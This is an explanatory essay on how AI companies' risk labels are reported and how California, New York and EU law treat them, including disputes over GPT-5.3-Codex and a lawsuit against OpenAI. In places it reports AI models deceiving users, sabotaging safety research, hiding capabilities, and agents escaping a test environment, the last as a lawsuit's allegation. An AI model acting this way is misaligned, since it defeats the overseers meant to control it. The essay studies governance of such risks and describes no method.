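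Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) have been misreported too, with one online reference site listing them as "CCL-0 through CCL-4". Google has no such scale, and there is no "CCL-0" for a model that hasn't reached any CCL.

The numbers probably come from Google's first framework, of May 2024, which numbered its security levels for model weights from 0 to 4. The entry uses exactly the same range, so its writer seems to have applied the security numbers to capability levels, though the writer may also have just imitated Anthropic's numbering. The false scale would lead readers to think that a "CCL-2" model was halfway to the worst danger, and to look for its equivalent among Anthropic's levels. A short reference entry could say instead that Google sets separate CCLs for each kind of danger.

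### The case for shorthand

Reporters need short words, and most of their readers have never heard of a capability threshold. The labels also often mark a real change. OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, then treated the next model in the series as High and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that these included sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Someone who learned only that GPT-5.3-Codex was "OpenAI's first 'high' model for hacking" would have overestimated how certain the classification was, but would have correctly understood that OpenAI was more worried than before.

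In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Here too, a reader who took the numbers as grades would still have identified the model that worried Anthropic more. Anthropic had defended this kind of usage in 2023, calling the phrase "ASL-3 model" colloquially useful.

Accurate wording is often as short as inaccurate wording. Altman's "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework" is twelve words long. OpenAI's help page uses ten, "the first model we are treating as High cybersecurity capability", and "treating as" signals doubt about whether the model has that capability. The Decoder, a news site, wrote "risk" instead of "capability" but said in the same sentence that the rating was precautionary.

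The companies are in the best position to fix this misreporting, because reporters shorten what the companies write. In the summary of its ASL-3 report, Anthropic wrote that it was preparing the ASL-3 Standard for future models that faced an increasing risk of "meeting this threshold". Here "this threshold" can only refer to the standard, so Anthropic described a set of safeguards as something a model might reach. "Needing these protections" would have been accurate and just as short.

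The loose version usually does little harm to someone who only wants to know whether a new model is more worrying than the last. It does more harm when somebody has to decide whether a company kept its word. The forum reader was trying to decide whether Anthropic had kept its promise about ASL-4, and the answer depended partly on whether Opus 4 had "reached" anything.

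## What laws take from company labels

California and the European Union already have laws on frontier models in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three mentions ASL-3, OpenAI's High level or Google's critical capability levels. A label can still have legal consequences in California and New York, because both states require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer's framework requires certain safeguards for a High model, and the developer designates a model High but leaves them out, it may be breaking the law.

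Whether a law covers a model depends on how much computation was used to train it. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, according to DLA Piper (2025). A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU threshold but not California's, however dangerous its developer thought it was. California places its fullest duties on "large" frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology describes as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

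### California's SB 53

An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 53 follows the recommendations of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results of its assessments, and how it reviews those safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The section sets no minimum for the thresholds or the safeguards, so the company chooses both.

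California's law has its own definition of a catastrophe. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. OpenAI's thresholds concern thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law and still be below OpenAI's High threshold.

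A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. This section of the law requires neither a state agency's approval before release nor a separate statement that the safeguards are sufficient.

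Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it, and about whether the company complies with its framework. A company that advertised "ASL-3" as proof that a product was safe could break this rule. It would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable in the circumstances.

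The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation for a company that breaks its own framework, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of 500 million dollars, and a much smaller share for today's leading developers, which earn far more.

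The invented model Heron illustrates how a label gains legal force under such a law. Heron's developer would have broken its framework, and therefore the law, if it had left the weights poorly guarded after the finding in March or launched the model in May with the filters that had failed. A competitor with an identical model could have launched in May without breaking its own framework if that framework promised only to "consider" filters.

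### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law closely follows California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* also lets developers define their own thresholds and requires them to comply with their own frameworks. It is slightly stricter in one respect, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. Penalties under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* rise to three million dollars for each violation after the first.

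The law also covers unreleased models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

An earlier version of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, would have required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and would have restricted deployment directly. Those duties concerned the safeguards and the release, whatever label the company had given the model. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records that legislators repealed that version and replaced it with the present article. The old wording would have been harder to escape by relabelling a model,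 but developers would also have had more trouble knowing in advance what a court would call unreasonable.

From January, a large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but being listed will not indicate whether a company's models are dangerous or well protected. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets the state office consider further reporting requirements later.

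### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter define their own tiers of risk for each danger, mainly by what a model can do. Using their own tests, they must then judge whether the risk is acceptable, taking safeguards into account, before they go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. They also report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, normally before the model goes on the market. The Code therefore requires a conclusion about residual risk, which a capability label doesn't give.

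| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Company sets capability thresholds | Company sets capability thresholds | Company sets risk tiers, mostly by capability |
| The safeguards | As the company's framework promises | As the company's framework promises | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable |
| The release | Public report before or at release | Public report before or at release | Report to the AI Office, and a judgement that the risk is acceptable |
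| Internal use | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state | Part of the same judgement |
| Effect of a company's own label | Indirect, through its framework | Indirect, through its framework | Evidence for the assessment, with no fixed consequence |

### The companies' compliance frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each define their labels in a safety framework, and each has written a separate document for regulators. OpenAI published its document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 and said it applies the "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to the company's duties in California and under the EU Code. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

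OpenAI's labels cover only some of the risks it has to assess for regulators. The company has no High or Critical level for manipulation, for loss of control as such, or for nuclear and radiological weapons, so a reader who looked only for "High" would miss those risks.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework sorts capabilities, including those for cyberattacks, into tiers. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy. A model that gets no cyberattack label under the voluntary policy can therefore still fall into a tier under the framework written for SB 53.

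OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If a company keeps its most ambitious promises in one document and its legal commitments in another, a court may have to decide which is the "frontier AI framework" that the company must obey. An outsider who finds a broken promise now has to check which document it came from.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

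In February 2026, before OpenAI had published its second document, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex and was treating it as High in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model treated as High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. These safeguards are meant to keep the model from deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

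OpenAI told Nolan that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a passage in the model's system card that was meant to clarify the rule. According to that passage, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

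The Midas Project's reading fits the published rule better. The framework's requirement depends on a High designation in cybersecurity and on the scale of internal use, and the entry for that level includes no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that he had read the documents and that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI wrote in the system card that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". It might have argued that this treatment was only a precaution and that it never found the model to be High. Even then, it would be hard to accept that a precaution activates the safeguards against misuse and not the ones against misalignment, and OpenAI didn't make that argument in its reply to Nolan.

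OpenAI's reading makes more sense as an account of what the rule should be. A model that writes excellent attack code but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to do serious damage on its own than one that can stay on task for days, so a company could reasonably save its strictest controls for the second kind. But OpenAI set out this condition in the system card, on the same day it needed to rely on it.

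OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI still concluded that the newer model lacked long-range autonomy, although it had assumed the same model had High capability in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. The evidence against autonomy may have been stronger, which would justify the difference, but concluding that the model lacked autonomy also spared the company a requirement.

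Even on the Midas Project's reading, California would have to prove more than the designation: that OpenAI's staff were using the model on a large scale and that its safeguards fell short. Releasing the model to customers wouldn't by itself trigger the safeguards requirement.

The good-faith defence in SB 53 applies to misleading statements, so it might excuse OpenAI for saying that it had complied. It doesn't apply to a failure to follow the framework. To defend against that charge, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that the framework never required the safeguards.

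SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to its framework before the release, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about, even with the same model and safeguards. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

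### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices and a plaintiff can use it to bring in breaches of other statutes.

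The complaint opens by describing in ordinary words what the models could do and how OpenAI protected them, and none of these allegations depends on whether OpenAI called a model High. The state alleges that the models can find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on their own, that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains the models and experiments with them, and that it missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment.

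OpenAI's promises matter more to the case than its labels do. The state alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it had robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A capability finding could help the state show that OpenAI knew how dangerous the models were, but the dispute is over whether the test environment was secure, which such a finding couldn't establish.

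*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed technical and independent reports.

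Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the unfair competition law. Its opening pages quote heavily from the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors about how much harm a catastrophic incident could cause. Whatever the court decides, company lawyers will have noticed that frank statements about danger can end up in a complaint.

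### What happens when a rule depends on a label

If a legal duty begins only when a company gives a model a certain risk label, the company has a reason not to apply that label. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because OpenAI had cautiously labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive evidence that the model was High. OpenAI might instead have left the label off, and the requirement for misalignment safeguards would not have arisen.

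The earlier example about precautions can show the size of this effect. There, needless safeguards cost 1 unit and a missed danger cost 19, so a company should act when the chance of danger *p* is above 1 in 20. Now suppose that designating a model also brings an expected legal cost of 3 units, because critics and prosecutors examine designated models more closely. The company gains from designating only if

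19*p* > (1 − *p*) + 3, which means *p* > 1/5.

A model with a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous would have received safeguards before, and now it would not. If the law imposed the same 3 units on every model of that size, designated or not, they would cancel out and the cut-off would return to 1 in 20.

A company could also drop the label but keep the safeguards, as Anthropic did for other reasons when it restricted some biology work on models it had judged to be below CB-2. The public would be just as well protected but would lose a warning.

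If a law names a company's standard, the company may be tempted to weaken the law by changing the standard. If a legislature had required "ASL-3 security" for certain models in early 2025, the requirement would have become weaker without a vote that May, when Anthropic excluded a broader group of insiders from the attackers ASL-3 had to withstand. SB 53 makes such changes visible by requiring a published justification, but it doesn't require the justification to be a good one. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back safety commitments.

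A third mistake is to treat a model's release as proof that the company complied. SB 53 allows a company to release a model at the same time as its report, before anyone outside the company has read it. If lawmakers or judges took the release as a sign that the safeguards had passed, nobody would examine the step most likely to have gone wrong.

### Enforceable promises

The best argument for these laws is that they turned voluntary policies into obligations. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. The Midas Project's complaint had legal weight only because SB 53 had taken effect the month before. Legislators would also have struggled to write the thresholds themselves. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026, and a statute with a technical definition from 2024 would by now be badly out of date.

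This is a good argument for starting with company frameworks, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. A company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise may prefer to make vague ones. If a court accepts ambiguity as an excuse, the company also benefits from its own unclear drafting. Judges in contract disputes often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and lawmakers could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. SB 53's sections on duties and penalties contain no such rule.

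Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said California's law should go further, a year after lobbying against it. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for others to compete. That may be true, but it has little bearing on whether the rules would work.

### Wording that would work better

A statute can avoid most of these problems by describing the model's abilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it separately, without using a company's label for any of them.

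| Wording that causes trouble | Wording that avoids it |
|---|---|
| "A model that its developer designates as High must have safeguards against misuse." | "A developer must have safeguards against misuse unless it can show that the model does not give untrained people substantial help with a cyberattack." |
| "The developer must apply ASL-3 protections." | "The safeguards must withstand sustained attempts by skilled testers to obtain that help, and the developer must publish the results." |
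| "A developer that has complied with its framework may release the model." | "At release, the developer must state what it found, which safeguards that finding required, whether they were sufficient, and who approved the release." |

Under the first replacement, a developer that couldn't rule out the danger would have to apply the same safeguards whether or not it announced a designation, so it would gain nothing by staying silent. A legislature would have to add a matching rule for internal use, triggered by how many people or agents use the model and what they can access.

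Under the third, OpenAI would have had to state on launch day that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, that it considered the misalignment safeguards unnecessary, and that this depended on a judgement about autonomy. The system card contained much of this, but presented it as a clarification of the framework. If the entry had been required, the Attorney General would have known exactly which claim to check.

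A rule that doesn't refer to a company's label would need to define terms such as "substantial help" and "skilled testers". To challenge a company's evidence, officials would also need access to the model and people who know how to attack it. A rule that refers to the label requires none of this, because officials only have to read the label and look up what the company promised. This simplicity is probably a large part of its appeal to legislators.
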